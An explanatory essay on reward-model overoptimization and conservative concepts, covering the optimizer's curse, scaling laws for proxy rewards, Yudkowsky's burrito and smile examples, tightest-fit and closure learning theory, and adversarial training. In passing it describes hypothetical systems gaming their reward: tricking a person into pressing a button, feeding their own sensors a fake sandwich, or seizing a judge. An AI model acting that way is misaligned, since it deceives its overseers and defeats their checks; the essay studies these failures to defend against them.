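# Conservative Concepts and Uncertainty-Aware Reward Models under Optimization

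## What goes wrong when a learned measure of good is maximized

A reward model is trained to score outputs, usually pieces of text, and the score is meant to reflect how good people would judge them to be. Developers of language models can't ask a person about every output, so they collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the language model until its outputs score well. The score they optimize is the proxy reward, and the quality it should track is the true reward. Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. One family of remedies treats unfamiliar or ambiguous outputs as not good until there is evidence that they are good. The argument for such a strict rule starts with how a measure that is accurate on ordinary cases comes to fail.

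### Searching for the highest score selects errors

An early proposal for giving AI systems good goals was to show them examples of the outcome to bring about, such as smiling faces. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes the classic objection. Even if every example is labeled correctly and the system has classified every face it has seen correctly, the labels don't determine how to classify things unlike any of the examples. The simplest rule that separates the examples accepts some of these things too. A powerful search for as many smiles as possible would therefore end in tiny molecular smiley faces, since far more of those fit into the same matter.

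A classifier seldom makes its worst mistakes on randomly chosen photographs. But a search returns the case with the highest score, and a score can be high because the case is good or because the error there is large and positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name in decision analysis. In the paper's example, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each with an unbiased error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 because selecting the highest estimate introduces a bias.

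The bias grows with the number of candidates. Let each of n answers have a true quality with standard deviation 1, and let its score be that quality plus an independent error with the same spread, both normally distributed. The top scorer among 10 answers then has an average score of about 2.2, of which 1.1 is quality and 1.1 is error. Among 1,000 answers, the average score is about 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error. The score overstates the winner's quality by more, but that quality still rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general version: with normal quality and independent normal noise, the expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in score, equal to the variance of quality divided by the total variance. Noise of this kind makes the search less efficient, but adding candidates never lowers the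 winner's expected quality.

Maximizing an estimate of value can favor bad options when the errors are larger for some options than for others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky coined, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Choosing the highest estimate selects one of the bad five about nine times in ten. A learned score is likely to have the same structure, with small errors near its training examples and large ones far from them. A wide search for the maximum will tend to end among the distant inputs, which are called out-of-distribution because they are unlike the training examples.

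### From pairwise preferences to an optimized system

Training a reward model usually starts from a language model whose last layer the developers replace with one that outputs a single number. They then show it pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that a rater preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to preferences. For a prompt x, answers a and b, and a score r:

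P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts r so that the formula gives high probability to the choices the raters made. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and zero doesn't mark a boundary between good and bad. The labels constrain r only at answers like those in the pairs, so its scores for other answers are extrapolations.

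The simplest way to use such a score is best-of-n: draw n answers from the language model and keep the one with the highest reward. Researchers measure how far this moves the outputs by the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the outputs y of the optimized system π, where π₀ is the starting system. The unit is the nat, from natural logarithms. For best-of-n the usual formula is

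KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

and the derivation is short. Give every possible answer its percentile u by score. A single draw makes u uniform between 0 and 1, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u under that density, and log u averages −1/n. For n = 12,500, the largest n that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, could afford, log n is 9.43 and the second term is almost exactly 1, which leaves about 8.4 nats. Each further doubling of n adds only about 0.7, so best-of-n is an expensive way to travel far.

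In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula, which much of the literature had treated as exact, is an upper bound on the true divergence. If a system has two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is close when every output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat.

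Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of the policy. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes a small update that renders high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the policy near its starting point, developers commonly subtract a KL penalty, so that the quantity to maximize becomes

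average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

with β setting the price of moving away. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). The exponential shows what an error costs. With β = 0.1, an answer that the reward model overrates by 1 point becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to equally good answers with correct scores. The penalty charges for distance, and it charges the same whether the reward at the far end is real or a mistake.

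### Measuring the rise and fall

Plotting overoptimization requires knowing the true reward, and collecting enough human judgments is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then all at OpenAI, therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3-type policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

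It rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The first is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b. At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, the gain is gone. The second falls more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the result of an experiment at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. That prediction is better evidence for the form than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

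Larger reward models withstood more optimization. The constant b, which governs the decline, shrank smoothly as the number of parameters grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of size. More data also helped, though less consistently. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many fresh comparisons helped considerably, while making four passes over the same ones didn't help. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

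The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but without a measurable improvement in gold reward, so its effect amounted to stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

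One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the highest-scoring answer was a sponge. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it was a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times the sponge's and a negative gold score. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score slightly above the sponge's. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages. The pothole's score also suggests that the gold model, itself a learned stand-in for people, can be wrong.

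Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to out-of-distribution failure. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization keeps lengthening answers past the point where length helps. In their account, ordinary noise explains only why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward.

### What later work confirmed and changed

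These results are from 2022, on models that are small by current standards, but the basic pattern has held up. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches that a high reward-model score is not enough and that the finished system needs fresh human judgments and adversarial tests. Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In their runs with a single reward model and deliberately noisy labels, a KL penalty of 0.2 stopped overoptimization but significantly reduced performance. This is slightly more favorable to the penalty than the 2022 result.

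Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold reward. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic fit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a theoretical analysis in which improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n-type methods.

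The effect of data, which Gao and colleagues could not reduce to a clean law, now has a candidate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model optimization as picking the best of many normally distributed rewards with only M comparisons to go on. They prove that the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed roughly

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

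where K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(pM), the data have nothing more to give, and further optimization only risks chasing errors. The logarithm is discouraging. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about a quarter if p is 1.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. Log M fit nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The study did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human labels.

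Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimization equally well. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that accuracy on a fixed set of stories was a poor guide to what happened once a policy began to write its own. The paper studied reward models that output their judgments as text, some after writing out their reasoning and some directly. It used them to train policies for creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter model as gold. The reasoning judges agreed with gold more often on fixed pairs of stories, yet the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. One policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, itself trained, rose to a gold rating of 803 (on the Elo scale, which turns pairwise wins into a number) and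 then fell to 501. An untrained judge of the same size was only 60% accurate, compared with 83% for the trained one, but its policy ended at 542. The reasoning and direct judges also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the difference in results.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a default

A reward model's scores can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is label noise, which arises because human raters disagree. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement at 60 to 75%. Collecting more labels on the same pairs averages out the noise, but the raters still disagree. If 520 of 1,000 raters prefer answer a, we know that the preference is close to even. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. An answer of a kind that no rater has seen may be excellent or terrible, and a thousand more labels on familiar answers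 may do little to show which.

An ordinary reward model outputs a single number, so a middling score may reflect many divided judgments or none at all. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that training with the Bradley–Terry formula supplies no measure of how well founded that number is. The absence of judgments matters more for overoptimization than division among them, since the 2022 gold model labeled its pairs without noise and the gold reward still fell.

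The proposal is to change the default treatment of unfamiliar cases. An ordinary reward model extrapolates from familiar cases and gives whatever score results. A conservative one would count a case as good only if it is sufficiently like cases already known to be good, and would treat the rest as not good until a person or further evidence shows otherwise. For a yes-or-no category, this means drawing a simple boundary that admits few cases unlike the known positives. For a numerical reward, it means pessimism, or scoring an output by a low estimate of its reward, such as the average minus a penalty for uncertainty. Either version will pass over some good but unusual outputs. But if the system can recognize when an answer is far from all the evidence, that answer can no longer be chosen merely because nobody has checked it.

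## Defining a concept narrow enough to exclude strange cases

Eliezer Yudkowsky explained deliberately narrow categories on Arbital, an online encyclopedia, with a guessing game. One player thinks of a category of numbers and, when asked, tells the other that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, as do three narrower rules: the odd numbers from 3 to 19, the primes from 3 to 19, and a list of the four numbers. "All odd numbers" is the simplest, but it also includes −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with the examples except being odd. The list includes nothing new. Yudkowsky wanted a simple rule that also includes as few cases as possible, which here means either the odd numbers from 3 to 19 or the primes in that range.

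A reader suggested that this was just a simple classifier with a large penalty on false acceptances, perhaps 100 times the penalty on wrongly rejecting a good case. That penalty would change nothing in the guessing game, because all four rules classify the seven numbers correctly and so incur no penalty. The preference for simplicity would still lead to "all odd numbers". A heavier penalty helps only if the training data contain bad cases that the simple rule would accept. Yudkowsky worried that the data may be ambiguous in ways the developers don't know about, and then they couldn't supply those bad cases.

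His main example is a system that must make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five other objects. If none of the other objects contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule separating the two groups need not exclude burritos that do. The developers could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example, but the system might still accept one poisoned with ricin or radioactive iodine. A conservative concept would instead stay close to the five good burritos, none of which was poisonous. It must still be broad enough to allow a sixth burrito that isn't a molecular copy of one of the five.

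Yudkowsky didn't present this as a complete solution. A conservative concept of a smiling face might require a living human head experiencing pleasure, which rules out molecular smiley faces but would still let a system produce smiles by giving people heroin. He also suggested flagging unusual steps in a plan for a person to check. He worried that a strong enough search might find loopholes in the conservative concept itself.

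Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues restated the problem for machine learning in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). Suppose a system is given detailed three-dimensional scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and must then produce a screwdriver. With the simplest concept, it might make an extremely tiny one because tiny ones are cheap to make. With the smallest possible concept, it would accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has seen. It can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it would report that it can't make a screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues look for a concept between these extremes, though they acknowledge that "conservative concept" may not be a natural category. One definition they offer is the set of cases that are unambiguously positive given the data.

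### Judging the burrito and not the photograph

A poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one in a photograph, so any rule that takes only the photograph as input must accept both or reject both, however narrow it is. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to draw the boundary around the causes of the data, meaning the objects in the world that the system infers from what it observes. Reward models for text have the same limitation, because the sentence "all the tests passed" reads the same whether or not anyone ran the tests.

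Taylor and colleagues sketched how a system might learn such a boundary. Their example is a system that should put a sandwich in a room, with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. The system could satisfy all three with a printed picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a trick that gets the person to press the button. To prevent this, the developers would first put a real sandwich in the room and record the state G that the system infers. The system would then score any other state S by its closeness to G:

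U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

φ is a learned summary of the state in a few features, chosen to predict future observations well. The printed picture and the sandwich look alike now, but moving the camera would reveal the paper, so a good φ should place them far apart.

The method fails if the system feeds its own sensors a simulation of a sandwich, since every future observation then matches what a real sandwich would produce. Taylor and colleagues proposed handling this case with features that can change only slowly. Just before the simulation starts, the system could still observe that there is no sandwich, so φ is far from φ(G), and a slow φ can't jump to φ(G) a moment later. They said the idea still needed formal work and experiments.

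In a comment on the burrito proposal, Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher, distinguished two cases. In the first, developers hope that the system will extend the word "burrito" to new objects as they intended. In the second, "burrito" means whatever some judging process would accept, given enough time, and the developers can run that process. Christiano felt hopeless about the first case. In the second, he thought that special work on conservative concepts was largely unnecessary. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a system rewarded by the judge will learn it and make definite burritos, because that earns the most reward.

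Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that no system could seize and that would detect poisons unknown to its builders. Christiano replied that the answer depends on how much stronger the judge must be than the system. A judge that examines only 1% of the outputs can use 50 times as many resources on each as the system did and still use only half as many in total. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough but wasn't certain. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a way for the judge to win.

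In the 2022 overoptimization experiments, the researchers could run the gold reward model at any time, but they trained the policy against a proxy fitted to the gold model's earlier labels, and the gold reward fell. Christiano's incentive works only if the judge keeps scoring the system's current outputs. Developers who train against a fixed reward model again have to hope that it extends to new cases as intended.

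### The tightest fit

Suppose two measurements describe every case, and the good cases are exactly those inside some rectangle R with sides parallel to the axes. The tightest-fit rule accepts the cases inside T, the smallest such rectangle that contains all the known good cases.

T never contains a bad case. Along each axis, T runs from the smallest value among the positives to the largest. R contains all the positives, so it covers at least that range. T therefore lies inside R, and every point that the rule accepts is good. The lecture notes *CS 395T Computational Learning Theory* use this rule as their opening example.

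The proof holds however the inputs are chosen. A search over a billion points would find no false acceptance, and neither would an adversary who knows both rectangles. Most guarantees in machine learning are weaker because they cover only inputs drawn from the same source as the training data.

The price is that the rule rejects good cases in the gap between T and R. The usual bound divides this gap into four strips, one along each side of R. If developers draw m good cases at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule will reject no more than a fraction ε of further good cases drawn in the same way, provided that

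m ≥ (4/ε) · ln(4/δ)

With ε and δ both at 5%, 351 examples are enough to bound wrong rejections, but the bound depends on where the cases come from. If a system proposes unusual designs, the rule may reject nearly all of them, including the good ones.

The same argument works for many other classes of concepts. In *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990) describe the general rule, which they call the Closure algorithm. It always guesses the smallest concept that contains every positive example so far. The class must be closed under intersection, which means that the overlap of all concepts containing a given set of examples is also in the class. Boxes in any number of dimensions qualify, as do lists of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. They also cite a 1987 theorem by Natarajan for finite domains, which shows that a learner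 can avoid false acceptances entirely, with a manageable number of examples, only if the class is closed under intersection and its VC dimension doesn't grow too quickly. The VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class is, is the largest number of points that its concepts can label in every possible way.

The Closure algorithm ignores negative examples and fits T, the smallest rectangle around the positives. If the true concept is a rectangle, no negative can fall inside T, so a negative inside T proves that the true concept is not a rectangle. Helmbold and colleagues' algorithm handles these exceptions by fitting the smallest rectangle around them and removing it from T. It repeats the process if the removed part contains known positives.

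Subtraction fits the data but loses the guarantee against false acceptance. The removed rectangle is the tightest one around the *known* bad cases, so it is usually too small, and the rule accepts bad cases just outside it. In the burrito example, a rule that excludes only botulinum still accepts burritos containing ricin.

### Accepting only what every candidate accepts

Some classes contain no single smallest concept that fits the data. Suppose the concepts are all intervals of length 10 on a line, and the known positives are 3 and 9. Every interval from [−1, 9] to [3, 13] contains both, and they are all the same size. The unanimity rule still works here because it accepts a case only if every concept that fits the data accepts it. In this example, it accepts the numbers from 3 to 9.

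Requiring unanimity among the hypotheses that fit the data gives the same guarantee for the same reason. If the true concept is in the class, it is one of those hypotheses, so every accepted case belongs to it. When the class is closed under intersection, unanimity accepts the same cases as the tightest fit, because the intersection of all the hypotheses that fit is itself in the class. That intersection contains the positives and lies inside every other hypothesis that fits, so it is the smallest.

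For other classes, a negative example can make the unanimity rule accept more cases. If we learn that 10 is not in the interval of length 10, the interval must start below 0, and every remaining candidate contains all the numbers from 0 to 9.

In *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) define the closure of a set of positive examples as the cases accepted by every hypothesis that fits those examples. Their test for whether a new case belongs to the closure is to label it negative and look for a hypothesis that fits both that label and all the positive examples. If there is none, the case is in the closure. The test requires a complete search of the hypotheses. For a neural network, failing to find weights that fit the examples but reject the case doesn't prove that none exist.

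Their paper also makes the question of the sixth burrito precise. Suppose each possible concept contains infinitely many cases, and a system is given only positive examples. The number of examples it needs before it can be sure of producing a new valid case depends on the closure dimension. The closure of a set of positives is the set of cases that belong to every candidate concept containing those positives, and the closure dimension is the largest number of distinct positives whose closure is finite. If the dimension is a finite number d, any d + 1 distinct positives have an infinite closure, so there is always a new case that belongs to every remaining candidate. If the dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for every concept in the class. *Private Uniform Language Generation* (2026) restates the theorem and builds on it.

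A class that is too permissive fails this test. If the hypotheses include every infinite set of objects, then for any object outside the five burritos, some hypothesis contains the five and excludes that object. The closure is then only the five burritos, so the system can make nothing new. But Li and colleagues also found classes for which a system can generate valid cases without being able to learn to classify every case. A system may therefore be able to make a safe burrito without learning the exact boundary of "burrito".

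In the guessing game, if a number must satisfy all four of Yudkowsky's rules, only 3, 5, 13 and 19 qualify, because one of the rules is just the list of those numbers. Without that rule, all the primes from 3 to 19 qualify. Requiring unanimity therefore means that one implausible hypothesis can exclude every new case, which is a reason to give the hypotheses different weights.

### Weighing size against simplicity

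The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum proposed such a weighting to explain how people learn a category from a few positive examples. In Tenenbaum (1999), in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, each example is a random draw from the true concept. A concept h with |h| members then gives each of its members probability 1/|h|, and n independent examples have probability

P(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

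if h contains all of them, and zero otherwise. This is the size principle. Small concepts gain on large ones with every example, because a large concept would have made it a coincidence that all the examples fell in one small part of it.

The four positive examples 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit both the odd numbers below 100, which have 50 members, and the odd numbers from 3 to 19, which have 9. The narrower rule is favored by (50/9)⁴, or about 950 to 1. The primes from 3 to 19 have 7 members and are favored over the odd numbers in that range by (9/7)⁴, or 2.7 to 1. But a list of only the four examples is favored over the primes by 9.4 to 1, because size alone always favors the rule that admits nothing new.

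A prior, meaning the weight each rule has before any examples arrive, keeps the concept from shrinking to a list of the examples. One way to favor simplicity is to halve a rule's prior for each bit needed to describe it. Suppose naming a property such as "odd" or "prime" takes 5 bits, adding a range takes 12 more, and listing four numbers takes 22. Each rule's total is the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to pick out the four examples within it, and the learner chooses the rule with the lowest total.

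| Rule | Members below 100 | Probability of the four examples | Bits for the rule | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 5 | 27.6 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1 in 6,561 | 17 | 29.7 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1 in 2,401 | 17 | 28.2 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 1 in 256 | 22 | 30.0 |

The bare list now comes last, but "all odd numbers" comes first. Averaging the four rules by weight gives 7 a 91% chance of belonging and 21 a 49% chance. If the rules start with equal priors, 7 has a 13% chance and 21 has almost none. Yudkowsky's list also omits a strong competitor, all 25 primes below 100, which would take only 23.6 bits in total. The primes from 3 to 19 overtake it only once there are seven examples from that range. So asking for a concept that is both simple and small doesn't determine the answer until someone decides how to weigh simplicity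 against size.

Developers would turn these probabilities into a conservative rule by accepting a case only if its probability meets some threshold. At 95%, even 7 would fail in the example with the simplicity prior. At 100%, every hypothesis with any weight would have to include the case.

The size principle also assumes that the examples were drawn from the concept itself. In Yudkowsky's game, one player chose the numbers to ask about, so the absence of positives above 19 partly reflects the choice of questions. If the questions were chosen without regard to the concept, every rule that fits the answers has the same likelihood, and the 950-to-1 advantage disappears. The examples also have to be independent. With 10,000 independent screwdrivers, the principle would favor a concept just 1% smaller than its rival by about 10⁴³ to 1, but that ratio would be far too high if most of the screwdrivers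 came from one factory.

Tenenbaum compared the model with the judgments of eight people. They accepted powers of two and almost nothing else after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted nearby numbers, and their ratings fell below even odds two or three steps outside the range. The full model explained 91% of the variation in the ratings, while the tightest fit alone explained 47%. The tightest fit did well when one small rule stood out, but it was too narrow when there was only one example or no obvious rule. A concept narrow enough to avoid all risk of false acceptance is therefore narrower than the one people usually have in mind.

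Language models have shown errors in both directions on this game. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples. Given a single number, o1-mini mostly accepted just that number, while people also accepted nearby numbers and ones that shared a mathematical property. Overall, its answers were closest to those of a version of the Bayesian model that had no prior and picked the most likely hypothesis.

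*CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine judgments, reports the opposite error in newer models. Given 15, 39 and 35 as examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted 41 in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. Only two of 11 people did. By the size principle, those examples are about 57 times likelier if the concept is odd numbers from 15 to 39 than if it is odd numbers below 100. The case shows that a strong model won't necessarily choose a narrow concept without being asked, but it doesn't show how common the error is, because the researchers selected it for the sharp disagreement between models and people.

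### The right hypotheses and the right features

All three methods assume realizability, meaning that the true concept is among the hypotheses. Suppose that two drugs are safe together only if their doses add up to 10 milligrams or less. A doctor has recorded two safe treatments, one with 1 milligram of the first drug and 8 of the second, and one with 8 and 1. The tightest rectangle around these two points contains every combination in which both doses are between 1 and 8 milligrams. It therefore accepts 8 milligrams of each drug, a total of 16, which is over the safe limit. A search for the strongest acceptable treatment would return that combination.

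Requiring all the rectangles to agree leads to the same mistake, since every rectangle that contains the two safe treatments also contains the dangerous one. The size principle would only make the learner more confident in it. In the MIRI talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor called realizability one of the main problems with learners that ask for a label when their hypotheses disagree. The hypotheses have to fit inside the system, but the world they describe is too large to fit.

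A richer hypothesis class is more likely to include the truth, but its tightest fit accepts fewer new cases. If the hypotheses are all convex shapes, the tightest fit around the two treatments is the line segment between them, where the doses always add up to 9. In a space with a thousand features, the convex shape around a thousand points has no volume, so a new case will almost never fall inside it. More generally, Helmbold and colleagues note that any class can be enlarged until it is closed under intersection, but this may greatly increase its VC dimension and therefore the number of examples needed.

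The choice of features matters just as much. If toxin content is one of the features, five safe burritos set its upper limit at zero, even if no one thought of poison. If the features are only weight, temperature and appearance, the tightest box does not limit toxin. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that optimizing an objective that leaves out some variables will often push those variables to extreme values. Conservatism spares developers from listing every poison only if the features already distinguish poisoned food from safe food.

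Including every measurable feature doesn't solve this, because the resulting boundary can exclude most ordinary cases. A new case drawn from the same source as n earlier ones falls within their range on a given feature with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). With five burritos, that probability is two in three, so the tightest box around them on ten independent features contains fewer than 2% of ordinary burritos. With 10,000 screwdrivers, the box contains 82% of ordinary screwdrivers on a thousand independent features, but essentially none on a million. Real measurements aren't independent, so these figures overstate the problem, but they show why a raw scan is a poor basis for the boundary.

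A concept's size and simplicity also depend on the features used to describe it. A range of screwdriver lengths from 5 to 20 centimeters covers 15% of a linear scale from 0 to 100, but 30% of a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100. "Prime" took 5 bits above because the description language included a word for it. In a language that had to spell out divisibility, the rule would take more bits, which would favor "all odd numbers."

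Taylor and colleagues suggested letting a network compress the examples to a few important features and then making new objects that resemble them on those features. They warned that the compression might have errors, so a very strange object could match the examples on every feature the network kept. Reward models face the same risk because their features are learned in training rather than chosen by hand, and a boundary that is tight in those features can still enclose answers that no rater would accept.

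## Training a classifier on the cases a search would find

Developers can't list in advance every bad answer that a learned boundary would accept, but they can run the search themselves before anyone relies on the score. They train a classifier or reward model, search for inputs it scores too highly, label those inputs as bad, add them to the training data and train again. This is called adversarial training, and the inputs found by the search are called adversarial examples.

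Developers have to choose how to search, who or what labels the results, and when to stop. They can follow the gradient of the score, mutate candidates at random and keep the best, or train a second model to produce candidates. People can label what the search finds, or a fixed rule can label all of it as bad. The obvious time to stop is when the search finds nothing more, though some methods run for a set number of steps.

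### What maximizing an image classifier produces

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran the whole loop of search and retraining on two image classifiers. One was trained to read handwritten digits from 60,000 examples and misread fewer than 1 in 100. The other, AlexNet, was trained to recognize 1,000 categories from 1.3 million photographs. An evolutionary algorithm mutated images at random and kept the image that received the highest confidence for each category. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped this would produce recognizable pictures. Within 50 generations, the digit network gave at least 99.99% confidence to images that looked like static.

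AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations of changing individual pixels, its median confidence was 22%, although 45 categories had an image above 99%. Evolving images with a generator that draws regular patterns worked better, reaching a median of 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. The patterns often contained some feature of the right object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Many repeated the feature, and the extra copies often raised the confidence slightly.

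Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the networks learn only to separate categories. The region that a network assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the region that real baseballs occupy, and images deep inside the larger region can score very highly. Averaging the scores of three networks with different architectures didn't solve the problem, since evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

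They then added the fooling images to the training data as a separate category. After 15 rounds of this on digits, fooling images made up a quarter of the data, but evolution still produced unrecognizable images that the network classified with very high confidence. For photographs, a single round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%, but only when the fooling category was about seven times the size of any other.

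The retrained photograph network had partly learned to recognize the generator's style. Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred on a website with the same kind of generator, and it put 45 of them in the fooling category. So the retraining that lowered the network's confidence also led it to misclassify recognizable pictures, and the lower confidence may not carry over to a search that makes images in another way.

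### Small changes that keep the original label

The usual form of adversarial training avoids the labeling problem by staying close to images that already have labels. For network weights θ and a labeled image (x, y), it solves

minimize over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner search finds the change δ, of size at most ε, that most increases the network's error. The outer step trains on the changed image with its original label. Nobody has to label the new image because a change this small can't turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat.

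In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) maximized the class scores of networks trained this way and obtained recognizable images. With one classifier per dataset and gradient steps on the input, they generated pictures, filled in missing parts and sharpened blurry ones. The training used only small changes to real images, but it also improved the results of a much longer search.

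Researchers disagreed about the reason. *MAGIC* (2022) contrasts the view that adversarial training teaches higher-level features with a conjecture that it keeps the gradients closer to the set of natural images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used gradients from an adversarially trained classifier to steer a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, and got better images than with an ordinary classifier. But a recognizable picture is only a modest test of a conservative concept, because a burrito can look right in a picture and still be poisoned.

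Keeping the label also assumes that small changes to the input never matter much. That is reasonable for photographs, but a small change to a protein can stop it from working. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, warned that making a model smoother may fail when the true function isn't smooth. They proposed lowering the model's predictions wherever the search ends.

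### Lowering predictions where the search ends

Their problem is to find the best design, such as a protein or a robot body, using only a fixed set of past designs x and their measured values y. The usual approach is to fit a model f to the data and climb its gradient, which tends to end at a design that f overrates. During training, Trabucco and colleagues therefore start from designs in the data, take 50 gradient steps uphill on the current f, and call each endpoint x_T. They then adjust f to reduce

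½ · average of (f(x) − y)² + α · [average of f(x_T) − average of f(x)]

The first term fits the model to the measurements. The second lowers the predictions at the endpoints and raises them at the known designs, so that the model doesn't predict low values everywhere.

To see what this does, suppose that f could set its prediction for each design separately. Let D(x) be the share of the data at design x, and μ(x) the share of searches that end there. With those shares fixed, the loss is lowest when

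f(x) = y − α · (μ(x)/D(x) − 1)

If searches end at a design three times as often as it appears in the data, its prediction falls 2α below the measured value. If no search ends there, the prediction rises α above the measured value. For a design that isn't in the data, the prediction keeps falling until searches stop ending there. In a real network, changing the prediction for one design also moves the predictions for similar designs in the same direction.

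The model's predictions are therefore pessimistic only in the places the search reaches. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the average prediction at the endpoints doesn't exceed their true average value. The proof needs several assumptions, including a limit on how steeply the true function can change. In practice, they adjust α automatically to keep the gap between the two averages below a chosen limit. The final search starts from the best known design and takes the same 50 steps as in training, so it stays in the region where the model was trained to predict conservatively.

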